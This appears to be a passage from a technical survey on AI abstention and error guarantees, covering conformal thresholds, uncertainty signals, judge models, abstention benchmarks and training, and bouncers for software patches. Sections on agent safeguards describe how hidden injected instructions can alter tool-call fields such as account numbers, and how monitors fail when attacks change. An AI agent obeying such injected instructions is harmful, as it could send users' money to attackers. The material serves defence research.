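The guarantee limits the failure rate across all scenarios, including those where the robot asked a person for help. In the kitchen trials, the robot acted alone about a third of the time. If 15% of all trials failed, and every failure happened when the robot acted alone, about 45% of the choices it made alone would be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. So a low overall failure rate doesn't show that the robot is safe when it acts without asking.

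### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues adapted the method to open questions, which have no fixed list of options. Their system samples several answers from a language model and scores the main answer by how many of the others agree with it. If the score is below the threshold, the system abstains. The threshold is the lowest one at which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions and α is the limit the user has chosen. With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most four wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong.

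Here, too, the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets five wrong is within a 5% limit, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. Dividing α by the coverage gives a rough limit on selective risk. The proof depends on counting errors this way because raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers given, though it can increase the selective risk, as it did with the patches.

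In one experiment, Google's Gemini Pro answered questions about when a person could have visited a place, given the rest of their day. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 10% limit on errors, the system answered 8.2% of test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%, so about 9.3% of the answers it gave were wrong. When the researchers instead scored answers by the probability of their wording, the error rate was almost the same, but the system abstained on 21.9% of questions. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scoring methods did about equally well.

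The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the language model decide whether each long answer matched the reference answer, and found four mistakes when they checked 100 of these decisions by hand. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

A conformal threshold can also limit wrongful rejections. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for stopping a model from reasoning at length about questions that lack the information needed to answer them. The method counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the model's written reasoning. For each clear question in the calibration set, it records the highest density of such phrases at any checkpoint. It then sets the threshold so that it stops the model on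 at most, say, 5% of new clear questions.

Setting this threshold requires no examples of unclear questions, which helps because nobody can list every way a request might be vague. But the guarantee doesn't limit missed errors, so even a program that never stopped the model would satisfy it.

### Limits on an agent's harmful actions

In 2026, several groups applied these methods to agents. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks every tap, swipe and typed entry that a phone-operating agent proposes before it is carried out. One model scores the action's risk, and the agent may proceed only if the score is below a conformal threshold. Otherwise, a second model recommends that the agent abort, think again or ask the user to confirm.

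The user sets a limit on harm. Feng and colleagues take a limit of 1% to mean that, on average, no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions will be harmful. But their formula divides the number of harmful actions carried out by the number of all proposed actions, including those the bouncer blocks. If the bouncer passes only half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful.

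CORA was tested on 150 tasks involving some danger, such as a payment to the wrong person, and 150 harmless ones. It intervened unnecessarily in 19% of cases on the dangerous tasks and 0.4% on the harmless ones. It judged when to step in much better than the alternatives, scoring 85% on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms, while AutoGLM, a phone agent without CORA's safeguard, scored 40%. But its rate of harmful actions on the dangerous tasks was 4.4%, slightly higher than AutoGLM's 3.6%. On a separate benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones. A conformal threshold cannot make up for a risk score that separates safe from unsafe actions poorly.

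### Averages that hide a dangerous group

A system can stay within a limit on its average error rate and still do badly on one kind of case. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studies this problem in tool calls, which contain separate fields such as a recipient, an account number and the text of a message. It aims to catch values that an attacker has changed through hidden instructions. A changed account number sends the money to a thief, while a changed sentence in an email may do little damage.

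A limit of α on the average error rate across all fields allows an error rate of up to α/p within a type of field that makes up a share p of the total. In one dataset, about 12% of fields specified a target, such as a recipient or an account, so a 1% limit on the average would allow errors in up to about 8% of target fields. On one benchmark, a bouncer with an average limit of 10% let through errors in 2.9% of fields overall, but it passed every target field that the attacker had changed.

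Their remedy is a separate threshold and limit for each type of field, which requires enough examples of each. With the conformal formula, 99 examples are enough to certify a 1% limit on average, because 1/(99 + 1) is 1%. Certifying the same limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 examples without an error, as it did for the patches. The researchers had enough target fields for the average guarantee, but only about 91 fields containing passwords and other credentials across all six models they tested, enough to certify a limit of about 3%. They pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, but a limit on the pool is again an average, so the error rate for credentials could be higher.

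The separate thresholds kept errors in target fields within the limit, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Without a defence, they completed 35%. With the thresholds, they completed 25% if the system replaced each suspicious value with a trusted one, and 10% if it blocked the call instead. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not try another way to finish a task after a rejection.

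Dividing the cases into smaller groups makes the guarantee more informative but requires much more data. To limit the error rate to 1% with 95% confidence in each of 50 customer groups, a company would need about 300 accepted cases from every group, all free of errors. However small the groups are, the guarantee still applies to each group's error rate and not to any individual payment.

### When new cases differ from the calibration data

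All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration data. Conformal methods formally require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change the probability of any result. An app update, a different mix of users or an attacker who looks for weak spots can break this condition. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated sets of answers to contain the right one 90% of the time, and found that this fell to 74% when the surrounding context changed, even though the questions stayed the same.

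Rahman and colleagues use a standard result to bound how much the error rate can rise when conditions change. If a threshold guarantees an error rate of at most α on the old cases, the rate on the new ones is at most α + d, where d is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. When d is 0.1, a guaranteed maximum of 1% rises to 11%. Nobody is likely to know d without collecting data from the new conditions.

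A threshold sometimes still works after a change that no theorem covers. When Rahman and colleagues switched to other models and attacks without changing their thresholds, errors in target fields stayed within a 2% limit in all eight new conditions. The thresholds also held in all 24 tests with tools that were absent from the calibration data.

A harder test removed the attacker's exact wording from the text the detector could compare with each field. The detector then ranked the fields worse than chance. A simpler bouncer, with a single threshold set on the old attacks, let through errors in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate thresholds on labelled examples of the new attack restored the guarantee and brought errors down to 0.04%. However, the system had to block or change 84% of the harmless fields, so the agent could do very little.

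Recalibration works better when conditions change slowly. In another experiment, the researchers made the detector gradually noisier over nine stages. The error rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7% with a single fixed threshold, but stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% when the separate thresholds were repeatedly recalibrated. Recalibration requires a steady supply of newly labelled cases, and the old thresholds remain in use until those cases arrive.

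Reweighting the old calibration data needs fewer new labels. Feng and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases from apps that people now use more often, and less to those from apps they use less often. This can correct for the change in usage, but it can't supply data on an app missing from the calibration set or reveal that a familiar button now does something else.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, weight past runs of an agent by their similarity to the current one. They also calculate how many cases the weighted data is really worth:

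effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 20 of 1,000 runs share almost all the weight equally, the effective sample size is about 20. With 20 ordinary calibration cases, the conformal formula can't certify a limit below 1/21, or nearly 5%. A low effective sample size is therefore a sign that the threshold rests on very little relevant evidence, however large the original data set.

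### Errors that add up over many steps

A guarantee on the error rate at each step only loosely limits the chance of an error somewhere in the task. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 50 independent steps has a 39% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). If the steps are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 1%, when all the errors fall in the same runs, to 50%, when no run contains more than one.

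One response is to set a much stricter error limit for each step. Keeping the chance of any error in 50 independent steps below 1% requires an error rate of about 0.02% per step. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 accepted steps without an error.

The alternative is to treat each complete run as a single case. About 300 accepted runs without an error would support a 1% limit for a threshold fixed in advance. Checking every step of those runs is just as much work, since 300 runs of 50 steps also contain 15,000 steps. But the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. This suits agents, whose later steps build on earlier ones.

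Opoku and Banahene calibrate whole runs in this way. They give each step j a risk score S_j between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into one for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

where T is the number of steps. One very risky step makes the run score high, and so do many moderately risky ones. Five steps with a score of 0.2 each give a run score of about 0.67. The calibration data records whether anything in each run actually failed, so the guarantee does not require the scores to be true probabilities.

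They also prove that controlling visible errors in the final answer does not, by itself, control errors made earlier. An agent might take a figure from the wrong document and still write a report that looks sound. A bouncer that scores only the report can't be relied on to catch the mistake.

A score for the complete run arrives too late to stop a payment made halfway through, so Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can halt the agent earlier. KnowNo instead applies one cut-off before every action. It sets the cut-off from the lowest confidence that the model gave to the right option at any step in each calibration run, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions.

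Requests for help also accumulate over the steps of a task. The food-sorting robot had only three items to sort and a target success rate of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of steps, so a person had to step in at least once in 92% of the trials.

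## Experiments on how a model can tell that it may be wrong

Every threshold in the previous section needs a score that is usually lower when the system is wrong. The score can come from the model's own output, from the activity inside its network, or from an outside check.

### Signals from the model itself

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

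P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, although some providers don't reveal them. Long answers score low because their scores are the product of more probabilities, so designers usually average the logarithms over the tokens. A harder problem is that the score measures the probability of one wording, not of the meaning. If a model splits its probability evenly between "4 July", "July 4th" and "the fourth of July", each gets about a third, and a system that rejects low-scoring answers may reject a date that the model would give every time. This may be why the Gemini Pro system in the previous section abstained almost twice as often when it scored answers by their wording instead of by agreement.

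Another method is to prompt the model to state its confidence, which works with any model and takes only a few extra tokens. Recalibration can correct figures that are consistently too high, but if the model states 95% for nearly every answer, right or wrong, no threshold will separate its errors from its correct answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence was a weak signal that carried over poorly to new tasks, along with evidence that further training can improve it. A variant prompts the model to judge its own answer true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

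A third signal is agreement among repeated answers, which the Gemini Pro system used. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compares meanings instead of wordings. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the entropy is

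H = −(sum over groups of p(c) × ln p(c))

Ten differently worded answers that all mean 4 July form one group, so the entropy H is 0. If five answers mean 4 July, three mean 5 July and two mean 14 July, H is about 1.03, which is a reason to reject the answer. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds to that.

The last internal signal is the network's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer will be right. Running a probe takes little compute, but training one requires labelled answers and access to the network, and a new model needs a new probe.

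Farquhar and colleagues compared a version of each of these signals across 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a signal gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy scored 79%. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 70%, and the spread of probability over wordings and a probe of the activations each scored 69%. The models, which included Llama 2, are old now, but even the best signal put about one pair in five in the wrong order, so any threshold that keeps most correct answers would also let through many wrong ones.

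Agreement between repeated answers does not reveal errors that a model makes consistently. A model that learned an outdated drug dose from a thousand old web pages may give it ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues targeted only errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and excluded those that come from wrong training data. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that when a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, its repeated answers do not always spread out over the options. Agreement also fails to reveal a consistent assumption about an unclear request. If a coding agent runs ten times on the report that "Export doesn't work properly any more" and fixes accented letters each time, the agreement does not reveal that the date column is missing.

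Activations might help with some of these cases, because they can contain information that never reaches the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and found internal signs that a problem could not be solved even when the models went on to answer it. A probe could pass that information to a bouncer. It would have much less to detect in the case of the outdated dose, because a falsehood learned from many sources may not differ inside the network from a fact learned the same way.

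### A second model as judge

A separate model may have learned the right answer to a question that the first model gets wrong. *EARS* (Xie, Lu et al., 2026) tested judge models at Shopify, an e-commerce company whose assistant passes merchants' questions to smaller models trained for particular jobs. Human annotators labelled 1,202 requests. The smaller models could not handle about half of them, because the request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a feature that didn't exist or had gone to the wrong model. Four judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then sorted the same requests.

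Each judge alone was right on 88% to 90% of the requests, and the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the most accurate. Requiring all four judges to agree raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.1% and precision, the share of rejections that were justified, from 90.5% to 96.2%. It also raised the estimated cost of handling ten million requests a month about twentyfold, from about $90,000 with the cheapest judge to $1.83 million with all four. The judges may do worse on new requests, because the researchers had used these to refine the judges' instructions.

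In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards to find out how often different models make the same mistakes. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, on average | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
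|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Exam writers include wrong options meant to tempt people, and two models built separately could both choose the same one. When one model checks another's answers, though, the cause of a shared error makes little difference, because the checker approves the wrong answer either way.

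Picking a judge from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for the other characteristics they measured. Shared architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that trend has continued, models become less useful for catching each other's mistakes as they become more accurate.

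Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. The overrating was worse for models from the judge's own company or family. A bouncer that graded this way would miss errors and reject correct answers. A judge that can inspect the working or look up a fact may do better than one that only compares answers, but Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known answers.

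### Executable checks

Deterministic checks, such as compilers, software tests and calculators, don't make the same mistakes as a language model, but they catch only the errors their rules cover. Once written, they often take little compute to run.

The Shopify system often wrote valid queries that did not do what the merchant had asked. A program checked whether each query was valid and could run, and a judge model assessed whether it matched the request. Before any training on abstention, 92.7% of the queries for selecting groups of customers passed the first check, but the judge accepted only 61.9% as correct in meaning. For example, a request for male customers aged 30 to 50 produced a valid search for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old". The system has no age or gender filters, so the search found nobody, and the assistant told the merchant that there were no such customers.

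If a model writes its own check, the check can also reflect the model's misconceptions. An agent that wrongly blames the export bug on accented letters may write a test for accented letters, which its patch will pass. Tests written beforehand from a clear specification avoid this, but a one-line bug report doesn't provide such a specification.

### Questions that have no answer

The signals so far have mostly faced questions with a right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested what models do when there isn't one, or when the question doesn't contain enough to find it. Their example is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 sets of questions and has more than 35,000 that call for abstention, of six kinds:

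| Kind | Why a model should abstain | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | "Who will win the 2050 World Cup?" |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
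| Underspecified context | The problem leaves out a needed fact | "Tom sells half his apples. How many are left?" |
| Underspecified intent | The user could mean several things | "How far is it to Cambridge?" |

A response counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", asked for the missing fact, pointed out a false assumption or gave a partial answer with caveats. A small language model labeled the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models' scores mean little.

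Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, and almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models generally answer more questions correctly, but size had little effect on abstention. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

Training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, which rules out differences in architecture or earlier training as the cause. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where reasoning training is supposed to help. The researchers had made mathematics questions unanswerable by deleting the facts before the final sentence. Allowing one of the reasoning models, s1.1, to reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems but did not improve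 its abstention, which got worse on one set of problems.

The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing number. A filter could reject answers when the reasoning contains such doubts, but precision fell when the researchers counted those doubts as abstention. This was a particular problem with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to question itself at length whether or not anything was wrong.

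A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model abstain, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but it is still useful to a designer who soon needs a better filter for unclear inputs.

Search tools can supply missing facts, but they can also make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered their abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8% on average. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on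 average. More reasoning had an even smaller effect on OpenAI's o4-mini, which abstained 46.6% of the time at low effort and 45.4% at high effort, while the computation per correct response nearly tripled. Models abstained more when the search results stated that the question had no answer. However, few web pages explain that tigers don't lay eggs, so a search based on a false premise is more likely to return related facts that make an answer look possible.

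### How late-2026 models handle missing knowledge

All the models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do much better on at least one test that deducts no points for "I don't know". In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, a right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Scores run from −100 to 100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When an earlier version of the test came out in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference between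 the two top scores.

The leading models reach similar scores with very different rates of wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer on 11% of the questions it did not get right. Together with its score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Leaving aside partial answers, Fable 5.1 has a coverage of about 90% and a selective risk of 24%, while Carbon has a coverage of about 63% and a selective risk of 7%. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check its answers, although Fable 5.1 would be a better source of ideas for someone who checks every answer.

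A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer many questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its score is not among the three highest, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

These questions all have answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge. It doesn't measure whether the same models would notice that the dog's weight is missing. The more recent evidence on missing information comes from smaller models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. The gap between answering and abstaining was still much larger in the reasoning models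 than in their ordinary counterparts.

### Training a model to abstain

If reasoning training discourages abstention because it rewards only answers, adding unanswerable questions to the training should help. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tried this in *Abstain-R1* on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. About 30% of these questions were unanswerable. One was to find x² + y, where y was never defined.

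The model earned a point for following the required format, plus these rewards:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A separate model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. If the reference said that y was undefined, "I don't know, because y is undefined" would earn the full point, while an explanation that identified x as the problem would earn only 0.3.

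The rewards determine when declining is worthwhile. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and p the chance of getting it right if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average. Declining and correctly naming the gap earns u − (1 − u), which is higher when

u > (1 + p)/(2 + p)

The threshold for u rises from 50% when the model has no chance of finding an answer to 67% when it is sure to find one. If the question is certainly answerable (u = 0), guessing always beats declining, however small p is. The reward therefore trains the model to recognise defective questions, which is the job of an input bouncer, but still favours guessing on sound questions that are too hard for the model. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for the same flaw.

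Liang and colleagues compared the finished model with several alternatives on a test set of about 2,900 questions:

| Model | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
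| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 and did better on answerable ones than the model it was trained from. Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserved its ability to answer. However, it was about ten percentage points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions. That version is the fairer baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by learning to abstain, because it also received extra training.

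If 100 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, and these rates held, Abstain-R1 would give about 93 fewer right answers than that version and about 150 fewer wrong ones. That would be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but probably not for trivia questions.

The improvement was smaller on tests built from other sources. The share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. Part of the 59-point gain on the main test may therefore reflect practice on similar questions. Including five examples in the prompt also produced most of that gain without any training.

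Tsvilodub and colleagues used a reward that also discourages long reasoning. They first ran an experiment in which people judged whether each of a few questions was answerable, then answered it or said what was missing. The 83 of 126 participants who passed the attention checks took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, although the missing information usually came up within the first quarter of their reasoning.

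The reward, called SURE, penalises whatever the model writes after that point. If the working has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to identify the missing information, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where a is 1 for a correct response, including a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. A model that finds the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then abstains correctly earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. It could also raise its reward by putting off any mention of the gap, but the researchers found that the trained models mentioned it at about the same point or earlier.

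The experiments trained three models with about four billion parameters and one with eight billion, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One rewarded only correct responses, and the other also subtracted a penalty for every token beyond a minimum length. The abstract gives SURE's average gain in abstention as 14.7%, while the results section gives it as 17.5 percentage points. SURE shortened the models' reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. The plain length penalty shortened the reasoning further but lowered that accuracy by 9 points.

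All three rewards improved abstention, including the one given only for correct responses, although the paper's title attributes the improvement to efficient reasoning. The correctness-only reward also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by just 2 points. In all three cases, about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on them counted as correct. The experiment supports using SURE to save computing time, but it is weaker evidence that shorter reasoning makes models abstain better.

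At Shopify, Xie and colleagues trained the smaller models directly on merchants' requests. The four judges labelled 13,800 past interactions, and each smaller model learned either to carry out a request or to return a reason for declining it. The main assistant could use that reason to ask a question or try another model. Labelling and training cost $3,293, less than using all four judges on 20,000 live requests. Training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, whereas describing the reasons for declining in the prompt raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement came in selecting groups of customers, where the correct response was to decline about a quarter of requests. Results barely changed in business analytics, where that was true of fewer than 2% of requests.

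The judge that did this scoring was based on GPT-5, which had also been one of the four labellers, so shared mistakes could have inflated the gain. Outside experts therefore rated 2,000 real requests from June 2026 and found that the assistant succeeded on 84% with the new models and 71.5% with the old ones. When the new models declined a request, they were right 93% of the time, but they still tried to carry out 30% of the requests they should have declined.

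## Experiments with input and output bouncers in software repair

Software repair suits experiments on abstention because a project's tests can show afterwards whether a patch worked. Mathews and Nagappan built BouncerBench on SWE-bench, which takes real tickets (mostly bug reports) from 12 popular Python projects and pairs each with the developers' fix and tests.

### Tickets, patches and prompts

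OpenAI had 93 developers label 1,699 of these tickets for clarity. Three developers read each ticket, and BouncerBench uses the most severe of their labels.

| Label | Meaning | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well specified | 396 |
| 1 | Some blanks to fill in, but one sensible reading | 653 |
| 2 | Vague, so that it is unclear what a solution would look like | 542 |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | 108 |

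A bouncer should reject the 650 tickets labelled 2 or 3, which make up 38% of the total.

For the output test, Mathews and Nagappan collected patches that coding agents had submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboards by April 2025. They dropped every ticket whose tests the developers had found seriously flawed, since those tests couldn't show which patches were right. They drew one patch at random for each remaining ticket, which gave them 642 patches, of which 237 were right and 405 were wrong. A right patch has to solve the reported problem without breaking anything that worked before. Of the wrong patches, 28 passed the tests for the reported problem but broke something else.

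Of the 642 tickets, 103 are vague. Mathews and Nagappan selected only wrong patches for these because they consider it unreasonable to credit an answer to a vague question. They left out six other vague tickets because agents had submitted only correct patches for them. Some tickets labeled "vague" therefore seem to contain enough information for an agent to work from, unless the agents had seen the fixes in training.

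The basic bouncer is a language model prompted to give an explanation and then one of four labels. The system rejects the case if the label is one of the last two.

| | Pass | Pass | Reject | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Well specified | Reasonably specified | Vague | Impossible to solve |
| Patch | Correct and precise | Correct but incomplete | Broad, missing key aspects | Incorrect |

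The label "correct but incomplete" is for patches that may fail in unusual cases. This prompt accepts patches with that label, but BouncerBench counts a patch as wrong if it fails even one test. A wrong patch can therefore be accepted even when the model labels it incomplete because of the fault that makes it wrong. Rejecting these patches too would probably catch more wrong patches, but it would also reject more correct ones.

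### What each bouncer caught

Mathews and Nagappan tested five models from early 2025. They also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on o4-mini and could read the project's files but not execute anything.

| Bouncer | Vague tickets caught | Clear tickets rejected | Wrong patches caught | Right patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.8% | 5.4% | 46.2% | 13.1% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 21.5% | 4.0% | 61.0% | 16.9% |
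| GPT-4.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.8% | 1.3% | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

The best input bouncer, o4-mini, missed nearly three quarters of the vague tickets, but about three quarters of its rejections were correct (roughly 174 of 231). Four of the six bouncers passed almost everything. Mathews and Nagappan credit reasoning for the better results, and the two models that reason before answering did catch the most wrong patches. The pattern is less clear on tickets, where GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, beat Qwen3, which does.

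Access to the code helped with patches. Codex looked something up for 39% of them. It reversed 137 of o4-mini's verdicts, correcting 94 and making 43 wrong. It had used its tools in about two thirds of the corrections. With tickets, it reversed 133 verdicts and made 76 of them worse. But it looked something up for only 40 of the 1,699 tickets, so the experiment shows little about whether reading the code would help an input bouncer. The lower catch rate could also be due to less reasoning, since Codex ran o4-mini at low reasoning effort, while o4-mini alone ran at medium.

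The bouncers were cheap. The Codex run, the most expensive, cost $27.35 for all 2,341 tickets and patches, or just over a cent each.

### Both bouncers together

Mathews and Nagappan then put o4-mini in front of an imaginary agent that produces the 642 sampled patches, and Codex behind it.

| | Patches | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bouncers | 642 | 237 | 405 | 63.1% |
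| After the input bouncer | 600 | 229 | 371 | 61.8% |
| After both bouncers | 333 | 191 | 142 | 42.6% |

A developer would have about half as many patches to review, and more than half of those would be correct. But the bouncers also discard 46 of the 237 correct patches, or 19%.

Nearly all the improvement comes from the output bouncer. The input bouncer rejected 42 tickets, which would have led to 34 wrong patches and 8 right ones. Of these, 20 were vague, and their patches were wrong only because the benchmark pairs every vague ticket with a wrong patch. The other 22 were clear, and 14 of their patches (64%) were wrong, close to the 56% for clear tickets in general. At the error rates in the table above, Codex alone would have released about 355 patches, 44.5% of them wrong, so adding the input bouncer lowered the wrong share by only about two percentage points.

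More than half of the input bouncer's rejections in this run were mistakes, compared with a quarter on the full set of tickets. This was mainly because only 16% of these 642 tickets were vague, so there were fewer for it to reject correctly. A company whose staff write careful bug reports should expect the same problem.

Mathews and Nagappan also applied both bouncers to the complete output of three agents:

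| Agent | Right before | Right after | Right patches lost | Average patch length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 55.9% | 63.8% | 16.6% | 12,000 characters |
| Amazon Q | 50.7% | 61.3% | 11.3% | 1,700 characters |
| OpenHands | 50.5% | 60.7% | 30.4% | 54,100 characters |

The gain was 8 to 11 points, about half the gain for the mixed sample, which had more wrong patches to remove. OpenHands lost far more of its correct patches than the others did. Mathews and Nagappan suspect that this happened because its patches were long, since the bouncers rejected long patches more often whether or not they were correct.

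### What the scores and labels measure

BouncerBench also gives each input bouncer an I-Score, which counts a decision for more when the ticket is very clear or very vague:

I-Score = (2/3) × (1/N) × sum of d × (label − 1.5)

Here N is the number of tickets, and d is 1 if the bouncer rejects the ticket and −1 if it passes it. Mathews and Nagappan describe the score as running from −1 to 1, with 0 for random performance. A bouncer that tossed a coin would indeed average 0. But one that passed every ticket would earn 1.5 for each ticket labelled 0 and 0.5 for each labelled 1, and lose the same amounts on those labelled 3 and 2:

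(2/3) × (396 × 1.5 + 653 × 0.5 − 542 × 0.5 − 108 × 1.5) / 1,699 ≈ 0.19

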